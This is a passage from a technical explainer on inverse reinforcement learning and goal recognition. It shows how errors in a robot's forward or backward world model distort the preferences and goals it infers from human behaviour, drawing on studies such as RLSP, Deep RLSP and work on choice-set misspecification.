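Under this rule, if the model underestimates a risk, the person seems to dislike the outcome more than she does. If it overestimates the risk, she seems to mind less, or even to like it. The same holds for good outcomes. Someone who waters a plant every day seems unusually devoted to it if the model predicts that the plant will probably die anyway. If the model gets the direction of an effect wrong, $\Delta p'$ has the opposite sign to $\Delta p$, and the inferred preference has the opposite sign to the real one.

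The formula fails when the model misses an effect altogether. With $p' = 0$, the robot expects Alice to prefer the bridge by 2 however much she dislikes falling in the water, so her detours give it no evidence about that dislike. The robot must either leave her behaviour unexplained or attribute it to something else, such as a dislike of bridges, which it would wrongly extend to sturdy ones.

An effect that the model fails to predict can also look intended. Suppose Alice opens a window for some air and rain soaks the carpet. If the model links wet carpets to someone emptying a bucket but not to open windows, a robot that simulates backwards from the wet carpet will probably conclude that somebody wanted it wet.

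### Options the person never had

A world model also determines which alternatives the robot thinks a person turned down. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A forward model can cause the same mistake. If it predicts that Alice could have walked through a gate that is actually locked, the robot will think she rejected the shorter route.

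The original maximum entropy method makes this kind of error because it treats lucky outcomes as ones a person can choose. Gleave and Toyer illustrate it with a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100 with equal probability, and a longer path that always reaches the reward. The method penalises the lucky outcome by only $\log 2$, or about 0.7, so it can predict that a traveller will favour the shortcut, although the longer path is better on average. When a real person takes the longer path, the method counts that as evidence against the rewards she actually has.

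Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from wrong lists of options in four simulated 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person picked the best route from her own list, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. They then compared the robot's behaviour with what it would have done with the right list, running 24 cases for each kind of mismatch.

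The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did, but the means differed. When the best route was on both lists, the average loss was close to zero. When the robot's list held all of the person's routes plus a better one that she didn't have, the loss averaged 0.23. It rose to 2.06, with a maximum of almost 25, when the robot's list also left out some of her routes. Then the route she chooses can be the worst one on the robot's list. In one example, she chose the less bad of two long routes through lava. All the other routes on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long walks.

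Most of these lists were random. In one further test, the researchers gave the simulated person a plausible human bias. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, although another route would have avoided the lava entirely, and the resulting loss was 0.67. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the robot's list too long rather than too short, because the largest losses occurred when the list lacked some of the person's real options. But extra options are harder to detect than missing ones. The robot will notice that an option is missing as soon as the person takes it, whereas watching people gives no such direct evidence that a listed option doesn't exist.

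### Matching features in a wrong model

Maximum causal entropy IRL adjusts the reward until the simulated feature counts match Alice's. It uses the world model both to compute a policy and to simulate it, so a wrong model distorts the simulated counts in two ways. The algorithm then compensates for these distortions by changing the reward.

Alice crosses the bridge on 12% of trips and falls on a fifth of those, so falls occur on about 2.4% of all trips. Suppose the robot chooses $F'$ by matching this figure. With $p' = 0.02$, even a simulated Alice who always takes the bridge falls on only 2% of trips. The simulated count never reaches the observed one, so the algorithm keeps raising the reward for falling. It ends up with an Alice who loves the water, while fitting her choices with the same wrong model produces an Alice who dreads it:

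| Learned risk $p'$ | Cost of falling, from her choices | Cost of falling, from matching her falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 190 | no finite answer: falling looks ever more attractive |
| 0.05 | 70 | 32 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −2 | about 0 |

The two methods are supposed to be equivalent, but Gleave and Toyer's proof requires the person to act in the same world that the algorithm simulates. Under that condition, the expected value of each next state cancels against the value of the state that actually follows. Without it, a remainder is left over. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, derive it for a learned model $\hat T$. In the notation used here, the log-likelihood of the choices equals the feature-matching objective plus

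$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s'} V(s')\bigl(\hat T(s'\mid s,a) - T(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the average runs over the states and actions that occur in the demonstrations. The remainder is large when the model misplaces probability between next states of very different value, such as the far bank and the river.

Because the average covers only what the person actually does, Zeng and colleagues conclude that training data with good coverage of the demonstrated states and actions is enough to make the two objectives agree. This is useful for computation but offers limited protection against inferring the wrong reward, because both objectives use the learned model to predict the person's choices. If Alice hardly ever used the bridge, a wrong $p'$ would add almost nothing to the remainder for any given reward. The inferred penalty for falling would still depend on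 $p'$, so the two methods could agree and both be wrong.

Sometimes no simulated policy can match the observations. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers an algorithm that has to match how often the person visits every state. It can succeed only if a set of linear equations, built from those frequencies and the assumed dynamics, has a solution. On the bridge, the equations have a solution only if $p'$ is exactly 0.2, because no choice of route changes the share of crossings that end in the water. Otherwise, a gap between observed and simulated counts persists, and the robot can at least tell from it that its model is wrong. If the algorithm has to match only the number of falls, there is no such gap at $p' = 0.05$ or 0.5, and it infers a wrong cost while matching the falls perfectly.

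### Choosing from a list of goals

Many systems choose from a list of candidate goals rather than estimate numerical rewards. Researchers call this task *goal recognition*. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes it as finding the goal that best explains the actions seen so far. One common approach compares plans and treats a goal as likely if the observed actions fit into an efficient plan for reaching it.

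A wrong model changes how long each route appears to be, which can change which goal looks most likely. Suppose Alice may be heading either for the town or for an inn further along the road, and she walks past the bridge. If the robot's map shows a usable bridge, she appears to be taking a longer route to town, so the inn looks more likely. But if a flood has washed the bridge away, the road is the quickest way to both places, and walking past the bridge isn't evidence for either.

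More observations mainly help a recogniser whose assumptions are right. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), a recogniser with a wrong model of how people behave was competitive with a correctly specified one after seeing only 20% of the actions, but did worse than it as observations accumulated. Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o barely improved with more observations. It had the true goal among its top choices in 44% of problems after seeing a tenth of the actions, and in 45% after seeing all of them. A conventional recogniser improved from 45% to 99%, and the newer GPT-5.4 from 47% to 79%. The prompts described every action correctly, so GPT-4o failed because it used the evidence poorly, not because it received a wrong world model.

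Experts usually write such descriptions by hand. *GRAML* (2025) notes that where none exists, some methods learn the model from data and then run an ordinary recogniser on it. The learned descriptions may have gaps. In *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018) tested how gaps affect recognition in 15 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before someone can take it, and effects. Pereira and Meneguzzi marked between 20% and 80% of these as only possible and added some false ones. The observed agent still planned with the complete, correct model.

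Their recogniser relies on *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved. As the model became less complete, the recogniser found fewer landmarks, the candidate goals became harder to tell apart, and false positives rose. With 60% or 80% of the model uncertain, its results on several problems were close to random guessing.

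The accuracy figures can hide this, because an answer counts as correct if the true goal is anywhere among those returned. On a grid problem with about nine candidate goals and half the actions observed, accuracy rose from 67% to nearly 100% as the uncertain share of the model went from 20% to 80%, while the average number of goals returned grew from 1.1 to 4.0. Missing knowledge mostly made this recogniser vague, which is safer than the confident errors on the bridge, provided that whoever uses the answer checks how many goals it contains.

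A goal recogniser's accuracy depends heavily on how it treats the uncertain parts of its model. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) compared a recogniser that ignored these parts with one that used them, scoring each by F1, which penalises both missed goals and wrong extra ones and has a maximum of 1. The recogniser that ignored them scored 0.44 when 20% of the model was uncertain and between 0.31 and 0.36 at higher levels. The recogniser that used them fell only from 0.75 to 0.65. Most of the gain came from checking, for each action the agent took, whether the goal would still have been reachable without it, which let the agent's behaviour supply some of the information the model lacked.

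Pereira also tested models learned from data, which are closer to the world models in the previous section. Neural networks learned to predict the movement of simulated vehicles, with a mean squared one-step error of at most 0.0002. On tasks with a horizon of 100 steps and about five candidate goals, a recogniser using the true equations ranked the right goal first 77% of the time as observations came in, compared with 46% using the learned models. Once all five observed states were in, it ranked the right goal first 93% of the time with the true equations and 67% with the learned models.

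On other navigation tasks, with a horizon of 20 steps and six observed states, the learned models did less harm. As observations came in, the recogniser ranked the right goal first 61% of the time with the learned models and 75% with the true equations. Once it had all six observations, it did so 100% of the time with either. Pereira suggests that prediction errors accumulate over the longer horizon. That fits the ten-plank bridge example, but the two sets of tasks also had different dynamics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the horizon. On the 100-step tasks, a second recogniser scored only 24% with the true equations and 22% with the learned ones. Pereira traced most of its poor performance to a planning algorithm that often stopped before finding good plans. Planning errors distort the predicted costs just as model errors do, so a wrong goal alone doesn't show which kind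 of error caused it.

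## Backward models and goals inferred from a single state

A robot that arrives after Alice has left must first infer what she did and then why she did it. If it uses a backward model to reconstruct what she did, it treats the reconstruction as if it had observed it, so an error in the model changes the evidence from which it infers her goals.

### Running a stable world in reverse

Different pasts can lead to the same present. If a marble is at rest at the bottom of a bowl, for example, we can't tell where it started. Because such dynamics bring different starting states together, they keep errors small in a forward rollout but amplify them in a backward one.

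Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, Alice's room loses half its warmth every hour, and her heater adds $a_t$ degrees. The temperature then follows

$$s_{t+1} = \tfrac12 s_t + a_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_t = 2\,(s_{t+1} - a_t).$$

An error in the temperature halves with each step forward and doubles with each step back, so after ten steps back it is 1,024 times its original size. Say Alice has kept the room at 20 degrees all day, with the heater adding 10 degrees an hour. If the robot's thermometer reads 20.1, the formula gives 20.2 degrees for one hour ago, 23.2 for five hours ago and 122.4 for ten hours ago. Even with a perfect thermometer, a backward model that was 0.1 degrees too high at each step would give a temperature 102.3 degrees too high for ten hours ago.

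A learned probabilistic model may never predict 122 degrees, because it has never seen such a room. Its training data also contain random disturbances, such as draughts and open doors, so it has to weigh the present temperature against what is usual. Suppose the training rooms had an average temperature of $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the disturbances had a standard deviation of $\tau$, and people set their heaters without regard to the temperature. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best guess for the previous temperature is

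$$m + K\Bigl(s_{t+1} - a_t - \frac m2\Bigr), \qquad K = \frac{2}{1 + 4\tau^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Without disturbances, $K$ is 2 and errors double as before. When $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, $K$ is 1 and errors stop growing. With larger disturbances, $K$ falls below 1, and each step back moves the guess closer to the average temperature of the training rooms. The error no longer explodes, but the guess is biased towards other people's homes. If the training rooms averaged 17 degrees, the robot will conclude that Alice's room used to be at about 17 degrees too.

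The robot may not know the heater settings either. Alice could have heated the room all day, or Bob could have come home an hour ago to a room at 5 degrees and turned the heater up to add 17.5. Both histories end at 20 degrees. To choose between them, the robot has to know who lives there and when they got home.

*AI in a vat* (2025), a theoretical study of world models, finds that a model can run in reverse only under restrictive conditions. It instead describes the past by a probability distribution over earlier states, given everything observed since. In the heated room, a robot with a thermometer accurate to 0.1 degrees could infer the temperature ten hours earlier only to within about 100 degrees either way, unless it had other knowledge to narrow the range.

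### Backward models in reinforcement learning

Most measurements of learned backward models come from reinforcement learning, where an agent already receives rewards and uses backward rollouts to learn how to get more reward. In *Recall Traces*, Goyal, Brakel and colleagues (2018) trained a "backtracking model" that starts from a valuable state and proposes actions and states that may have led there. The agent then learns by imitating these imagined traces. The method improved on two standard algorithms on every simulated walking robot tested. In a U-shaped maze, a four-legged robot learned to reach 63% of the floor in 155 training steps instead of 275.

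Goyal and colleagues kept their traces to between 10 and 50 steps, because longer ones increasingly depart from paths the agent could have taken from its own starting point. They also trained the model only on the agent's most successful trajectories. This is sensible for an agent looking for good routes, but a robot that used such a model to infer goals would be assuming from the start that whoever left the room in this state had meant to leave it that way.

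Faster learning doesn't show that the imagined pasts are accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, measured accuracy directly by training forward and backward models with the same architecture on 24 datasets from simulated mazes and robots. The backward model had the higher one-step error on 18 datasets and the lower error on five, with one tie. The gap was often small, but on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the backward model's error was between 2.4 and 11 times as large:

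| Dataset | Forward error | Backward error |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze, sparse reward | 0.0062 | 0.0061 |
| Hopper, random actions | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Walker, random actions | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained controller | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 0.13 | 1.42 |

Friction and impacts with the ground could explain part of the gap, since they damp out differences between movements, but the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. Wang and colleagues limited their backward rollouts to five steps, and to one step on HalfCheetah and Walker.

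Even so, backward rollouts worked better than forward ones for their purpose of learning a policy from a fixed dataset without further trials. In 9 of 12 maze tasks, the agent trained on backward rollouts scored higher than an otherwise identical agent trained on forward rollouts. The difference was largest in a U-shaped maze, where the backward agent scored 139.5 and the forward agent 8.1. The recorded paths in that maze never touched a wall, so a forward rollout could pass through one towards the goal, whereas a backward rollout always ended at a place that some recorded path had reached.

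*Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* combines the two directions by simulating $k_1$ steps back and $k_2$ steps forward from a real state. Errors then compound over the longer of the two branches instead of over all $k_1+k_2$ steps. If both models are about equally accurate, the model-error term in the bound on expected reward shrinks in proportion to this reduction in steps. On a pendulum and a version of Hopper, two short rollouts from the middle of a trajectory had much less error than one long forward rollout of the same total length. On that Hopper task, the best policies came from backward and forward branches of equal length. On Ant, the researchers used unequal lengths because the backward model was much less accurate than the forward one.

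The robot in Alice's room can't halve the distance in this way, because the state it observes is the end of the trajectory, not the middle. Model errors also do more harm here than in backward planning. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) argues that backward planning may tolerate model errors better than forward planning. With a wrong forward model, the agent learns false consequences for a state it really visits, whereas with a wrong backward model it mostly learns what to do in a fictional state that it may never encounter. This argument fails for goal inference, because the robot uses the fictional states as evidence about what the person wanted.

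Later methods have continued to limit how much they rely on backward models. *Backward Imitation and Forward Reinforcement Learning via Bi-directional Model Rollouts* (2022) has the agent imitate backward rollouts but keeps them short. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a world model for robot control, learns to predict backwards only to improve its internal representation of the scene, and makes no backward predictions after training.

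### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

How much a robot can infer about people's wishes from an intact vase depends on what they did earlier. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of her walks across the room, while someone who cares never would. After five walks, an intact vase is 32 times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After one walk, it is only twice as likely. If all her walks were on the far side of the room, the robot can't infer anything from the vase about whether she cares.

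Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP). Number the steps so that the robot observes state $s_0$ and Alice started $H$ steps earlier in state $s_{-H}$. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists features such as the number of broken vases and $\theta$ lists their weights. RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable, adding up all the ways in which Alice could have produced it:

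$$p(s_0\mid\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(s_{-H}, a_{-H}, \dots, a_{-1}, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

To improve its current guess, the algorithm uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(s_0\mid\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pasts}\,\mid\, s_0,\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{past}\mid\theta)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the adjustment that maximum causal entropy IRL would make if it were given that past as data. RLSP averages these adjustments over every possible past, weighting each by its probability given the observed state and the current guess about what Alice wants. The robot's inferences about what she did therefore depend partly on that guess.

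Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small gridworlds, with hand-written features and the true transition function. In most of the tests, the robot also had an explicit but incomplete instruction. In one, the robot was told only to reach a purple door, and it would have walked through the vase to get there. RLSP inferred a penalty for broken vases and added it to the instruction, so the robot walked around the vase. RLSP also inferred a small reward for carpets, because most of the paths Alice could have taken happened to cross one.

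Simpler safeguards did well with the vase but failed elsewhere. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot penalised for any departure from the observed state immediately broke the train to stop it from changing position. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because Alice's wishes weren't needed to explain why the train was moving. In another test, the robot found two apples in a basket and had no instructions. RLSP inferred that it should harvest apples, while the safeguards that penalise change led it to leave apples on the trees. When the robot found a running train and one battery fewer than before, RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The second inference was wrong, but the robot still correctly replaced the battery.

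These experiments did not use a learned model, but they show what happens when the robot is wrong about where Alice started or how long she had been acting. One room had a vase far from Alice's route. When RLSP was given her starting point, it inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and the robot walked through it on the way to its own goal. When RLSP treated every starting point as equally likely, its inference included routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot went around it. This outcome was better, but it relied on routes Alice had never taken. In the ordinary vase room, the same uncertainty about her starting point weakened the inferred penalty, because many of the additional routes gave her no chance to break anything.

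The assumed horizon has a similar effect. If RLSP assumes that Alice acted for only a step or two, it can learn little about her goals. If it assumes too many steps, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases. But two apples in a basket become evidence that she hardly cares about apples, since in 100 steps she could have collected far more. The robot therefore performed worse on the apple task, though it still avoided the vase.

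### Deep RLSP

RLSP has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in a small gridworld. *Deep RLSP*, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, samples pasts from a backward model instead. It also learns its own features, using a neural network that represents each state by 30 numbers. To update the reward, it repeats three steps:

1. Start at the observed state and roll back $H$ steps, using a backward policy to propose each action and the backward model to predict each earlier state. Add up the features along the way.
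2. Start at the imagined beginning, $s_{-H}$, and roll forward $H$ steps with a policy trained on the current reward. Add up the features again.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the difference:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{back}}\Bigl[\sum_{t=-H}^{0}\phi(s_t)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Bigl[\sum_{t=-H}^{0}\phi(s'_t)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward rollouts start from an intact vase, so the vase is intact in all of them. In the forward rollouts, a simulated Alice who wants it broken soon breaks it. The difference lowers the reward for broken vases, and the updates continue until both sets of rollouts have the same average features.

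The update cannot distinguish features that Alice chose from features that the backward model got wrong. Suppose the room is again at 20 degrees and the robot's current guess, that Alice wants it at 20, is correct. With a perfect reading, both rollouts stay at 20 degrees and the weights don't change. With a reading of 20.1, the backward rollout starts at 122.4 degrees and cools slowly, because the heater is adding 10 degrees an hour. In the forward rollout, a simulated Alice who wants 20 degrees switches the heater off at 122.4, and the room reaches 20 within three hours. Over ten hours, the backward rollout is on average about 5 degrees warmer than the forward one. The algorithm treats this extra warmth as Alice's choice and raises its reward for warmth.

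A backward model that predicts the average temperature in its training data can cause the opposite mistake. If that average is 17 degrees, the backward rollout stays at 17 until the last step, while the forward rollout warms to 20 at once. The backward temperatures add up to 27 degrees less over the ten hours, so the algorithm lowers its reward for warmth, and Alice appears to prefer the training average.

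One simplification in Deep RLSP makes this worse. The exact gradient for an imagined past contains a further term,

$$\sum_{t=-H}^{-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\bigl[F_{t+1}(s')\bigr] - F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Bigr),$$

where $F_{t+1}(s)$ is the total of the features expected from state $s$ onwards. It corrects for luck, meaning outcomes that followed from Alice's actions but that she didn't choose. Lindner and colleagues left it out because it is expensive to compute and averages to zero. But it averages to zero only if the imagined transitions follow the true dynamics, and those of a faulty backward model do not. A room at 17 degrees whose heater adds 10 should reach 18.5 an hour later, so a past in which it stays at 17 loses 1.5 degrees an hour for no physical reason. Keeping the term would have cut the error in the example from 27 degrees to 15. The rest would have remained,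 because the imagined Alice still heats a room at 17 degrees less than someone who wants 20 would.

### Keeping the rollouts short

Lindner and colleagues limited these errors mainly by looking back no more than ten steps. They used a curriculum that began with $H = 1$ and added a step when the updates became small or after ten updates, whichever came first. Short rollouts are more accurate and easier to bring into agreement, and they found the curriculum crucial for performance. Extending the horizon to 30 steps made the results worse. Imagined trajectories of up to ten steps seemed reasonable to them, but the errors became much larger between 10 and 30 steps.

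They also used the true simulator to correct imagined transitions before reusing them as training data. For each imagined step from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, they placed the simulator in state $s$, applied $a$, and replaced $s'$ with the result. This relabelling keeps impossible transitions out of the policies' training data. They can still affect the reward update, because the algorithm takes the features for that update from the uncorrected backward rollouts.

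Lindner and colleagues trained the backward model on 1,000 trajectories of a robot moving at random and clipped its predictions to the range of values in those data. Clipping stops the predictions from growing out of control, as they did in the heated room, but it also confines every imagined past to the range that random behaviour produced. On the task of balancing a pendulum, random actions let the pendulum fall almost immediately, so the data contained no examples of a balanced one. The researchers had to add examples from an expert controller that could already do the task. A robot that encountered an unfamiliar human skill would have no such controller to learn from.

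Training on varied data also meant giving up any information about where the trajectory began. In principle, the algorithm could then infer a past in which nothing happened and the observed state had always been there. This problem did not arise in the experiments, and weighting the imagined pasts by how closely they matched likely starting states made little difference on most tasks.

### Results on simulated robots

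In the gridworlds, with hand-written features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever exact RLSP did. For the simulated robots, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour, and then trained a new policy on the inferred reward. They compared it with three simpler methods. *AverageFeatures* ignores the past altogether and rewards states whose features resemble the average of the observed ones. *Waypoints* rewards being close to any one of the observed states. GAIL, an established imitation method, trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the examples, and it also received the actions. The table gives each policy's score on the true reward, averaged over three runs:

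| Task (score when trained on the true reward) | States | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000) | 1 | 303 | 6 | – | 1,000 |
| | 10 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| | 50 | 339 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 | 6,466 | – | −288 |
| | 10 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −10 | −296 |
| | 50 | 6,078 | 4,504 | −126 | −54 |
| Cheetah, backward (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 | 12,443 | – | −335 |
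| | 10 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −80 | −283 |
| | 50 | 7,588 | 11,616 | −509 | 2,113 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall (3,274) | 1 | 68 | 99 | – | 991 |
| | 10 | 47 | 159 | 58 | 813 |
| | 50 | 72 | 65 | 14 | 501 |
| Hopper, penalty for falling (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 | 2,537 | – | 990 |
| | 10 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |
| | 50 | 1,667 | 2,078 | 1,612 | 508 |

The comparison with AverageFeatures is the best evidence on whether simulating the past helps. AverageFeatures scored higher in 9 of the 15 rows, and from a single state of the cheetah running backward it reached 12,443, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP. Lindner and colleagues explain that one state specifies running very well because it includes the speeds of the joints, so a robot that tries to stay in similar states will run. On these tasks, there was little to learn from the past, and simulating it may have added more error than information.

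On the pendulum, AverageFeatures failed completely, while Deep RLSP averaged about 300. With one state, Deep RLSP's standard error was 299, which suggests that one of the three runs nearly solved the task and the other two failed. GAIL solved it every time, using actions that Deep RLSP was not given. Deep RLSP's low scores in the version of Hopper that ends at a fall are misleading, because its policies did hop but often fell over, while GAIL's scored higher by standing still or falling slowly.

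The best evidence that simulating the past helps comes from two more complicated cheetah skills. Given a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell. From 50 states it learned to make large jumps. Neither AverageFeatures nor Waypoints produced anything similar. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their numerical comparison was inconclusive. They suspect the ten-step horizon caused some of the falls, since nothing in such short rollouts favours staying upright for longer.

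These successes are stronger evidence for the quality of the policies than for the accuracy of the inferred rewards. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies more thoroughly on the rewards inferred from the two skills, performance got worse. The jumping became erratic, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or flip forward. If the rewards had described the skills accurately, more training should have improved performance. The researchers attribute the problem to the short policy training in each round of their algorithm, and lengthening that training reduced the problem in preliminary tests.

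The experiments only partly isolate backward error. The forward rollouts used the true simulator, which removes one source of error, but the features, the policy and the backward policy were all learned and could all have lowered the scores. None of the reported runs used an exact backward model, which would have separated these causes. When the researchers also tried a learned forward model, the inferred reward and policy worked inside the model but not in the actual environment, so agreement between backward and forward rollouts is not proof of accuracy. They also report that it was "quite hard" to train sufficiently good backward models and policies, and that this could be a serious obstacle to using the method in practice.

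### Inferring a goal from a snapshot

People make similar inferences from photographs. If they see a woman holding a key beside a locked door, they guess where she has been and where she is going. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for making such inferences from a snapshot. Unlike RLSP, it considers pasts of any length and doesn't assume that the robot sees the end of the person's journey.

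For a snapshot $x$ and a candidate goal $g$, the algorithm estimates

$$p(x\mid g) = \sum_{\text{paths through } x} \frac{p(\text{path}\mid g)}{\text{length of the path}}.$$

The division reflects the assumption that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any moment of the journey. An earlier method estimated this sum by simulating journeys from possible starting points and discarding those that never passed through $x$. It discarded nearly all of them and needed more than 300,000 samples per goal on a seven-by-seven grid.

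Chandra and colleagues borrowed a solution from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera instead of following every ray from every lamp. Their algorithm starts at the snapshot and extends each path forwards to the goal and backwards into the past. At each backward step it proposes a previous state, then multiplies the weight of the path by

$$\frac{P(\text{previous} \to \text{current}\mid g)}{q(\text{previous})},$$

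where $P$ is the probability of that move according to the forward model and $q$ is the probability with which the algorithm proposed it. If the algorithm proposes some previous state twice as often as it should, the weight halves that state's contribution. A poor backward guess therefore makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

Deep RLSP has no such safeguard, because it averages over its imagined pasts as though the backward model had the right probabilities. A robot with a good forward model could in principle use a learned backward model only to propose pasts, and correct the proposals with weights of this kind. This would work only if the backward model had some chance of proposing each past that matters, and over long paths a few samples might carry almost all the weight. Errors in the forward model would also remain, since the weights depend on it.

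With ten samples per goal, the algorithm came much closer to its own long-run answer than the earlier method. In a puzzle where a person needs keys to reach a gem, the average gap was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the earlier method. The advantage was smaller when the reference was 10,000 samples of the earlier method, with gaps of 0.41 for the algorithm and 0.67 for the earlier method. The algorithm also worked on a task with no movement through space, in which someone leaves the room while spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer has to guess the word and which blocks she touched.

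The algorithm's inferences correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who saw the same snapshots. This is good evidence that the algorithm reasons about snapshots much as people do, but weaker evidence that either the algorithm or people infer the right goal, because both could make the same mistakes. The algorithm also had a correct description of each puzzle's rules and a short list of possible goals. Chandra and colleagues point out that its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals on the list.

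Much of the work on goal recognition avoids these difficulties by starting from a record of actions, as the language-model tests by Gusmão and colleagues do. A robot that has been in the room before can also avoid simulating backward in time. *Back to the Future* (2026) presents a method for robots that see an object only occasionally and predict its movement in between. When a new observation contradicts the prediction, the method estimates how the error built up, corrects an earlier state, and runs the forward model again from there. The learned dynamics can therefore produce each state it carries forward. The method needs an earlier state to start from, which a robot seeing Alice's room for the first time doesn't have.

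## How large the reward error can be for a given model error

On the ten-plank bridge, an error of a few percentage points in the slip rate gave the inferred reward the wrong sign. Several theorems address how bad this can get in general, and at first sight they disagree. Some keep the damage in proportion to the model error, while another lets the smallest model error reverse a person's apparent preferences. To compare them, it helps to have one measure of how wrong a model is. Write $T$ for the dynamics that produced the behaviour and $\hat T$ for those the robot assumes. The mismatch is

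$$d = \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\bigl|\hat T(s'\mid s,a) - T(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|.$$

The mismatch is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities of all possible next states, taken for the state and action where that sum is largest. If the vase falls 5% of the time when Alice squeezes past it and the model assigns this a probability of 0%, the sum is 0.10, because the model is off by 0.05 for the fallen vase and by 0.05 for the standing one. The largest possible mismatch is 2.

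### Lost performance

Viano and colleagues compared two learners that use maximum causal entropy IRL to match how often an expert visits each state. One learner observes an expert acting in the learner's own environment. The other observes an expert with the same goals in an environment with different dynamics. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward, the values of the two resulting policies differ by at most

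$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrongly predicted next state can be worth up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the other because the same error can recur at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch $d$. Values then lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20. The bound is therefore informative only if $d$ is below about 0.22, which means the model misplaces less than about 11% of the probability for any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on misplaced probability falls to about 1%.

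This loss is measured in the learner's environment, using the true reward. As one application, Viano and colleagues suggest a learner that first builds a simulator of the expert's environment and then matches the expert's behaviour inside it. The learner's environment is then the simulator, so the theorem limits how much worse the policy does in the simulator, but not in Alice's real environment.

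Rewards in this analysis depend only on the state, so a policy that visits each state in the simulator as often as Alice visits it in her real house earns the same reward in the simulator as she earns at home. Moving that policy to the real house changes its value by at most $90d$, so it earns at most $90d$ less than Alice there. This limit assumes that some policy can match her visits exactly in the simulator, which may be impossible if the model is wrong.

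In a small example from the same paper, the loss is a tenth of the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and the other to a bad state worth −1 per step. In the expert's world, the good action fails with probability $\epsilon$ and leads to the bad state, while in the learner's world it never fails. To match the expert's record, the learner has to choose the bad state with probability $\epsilon$. Its loss is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the mismatch $d$, or $9d$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to $d$, but it does not reach the bound, which Viano and colleagues describe as tight.

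They also ran the standard algorithm in four simulated gridworlds and a fifth grid with a more complicated reward. Up to 20% of the expert's moves ended on a random square, compared with 0%, 5% or 10% of the learner's. Performance fell roughly linearly as the gap between these rates widened. At the widest gap, the mismatch was close to 0.4, where the bound for $\gamma = 0.9$ would allow any possible loss.

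None of this limits the error in the inferred reward itself. Two very different reward functions can lead to the same policy in the learner's environment, and the theorem does not distinguish between them.

### The nearest reward that fits

A result about the rewards themselves comes from Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. Instead of analysing one algorithm, they study the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. They prove that a reward function belongs to this set exactly when it has the form

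$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

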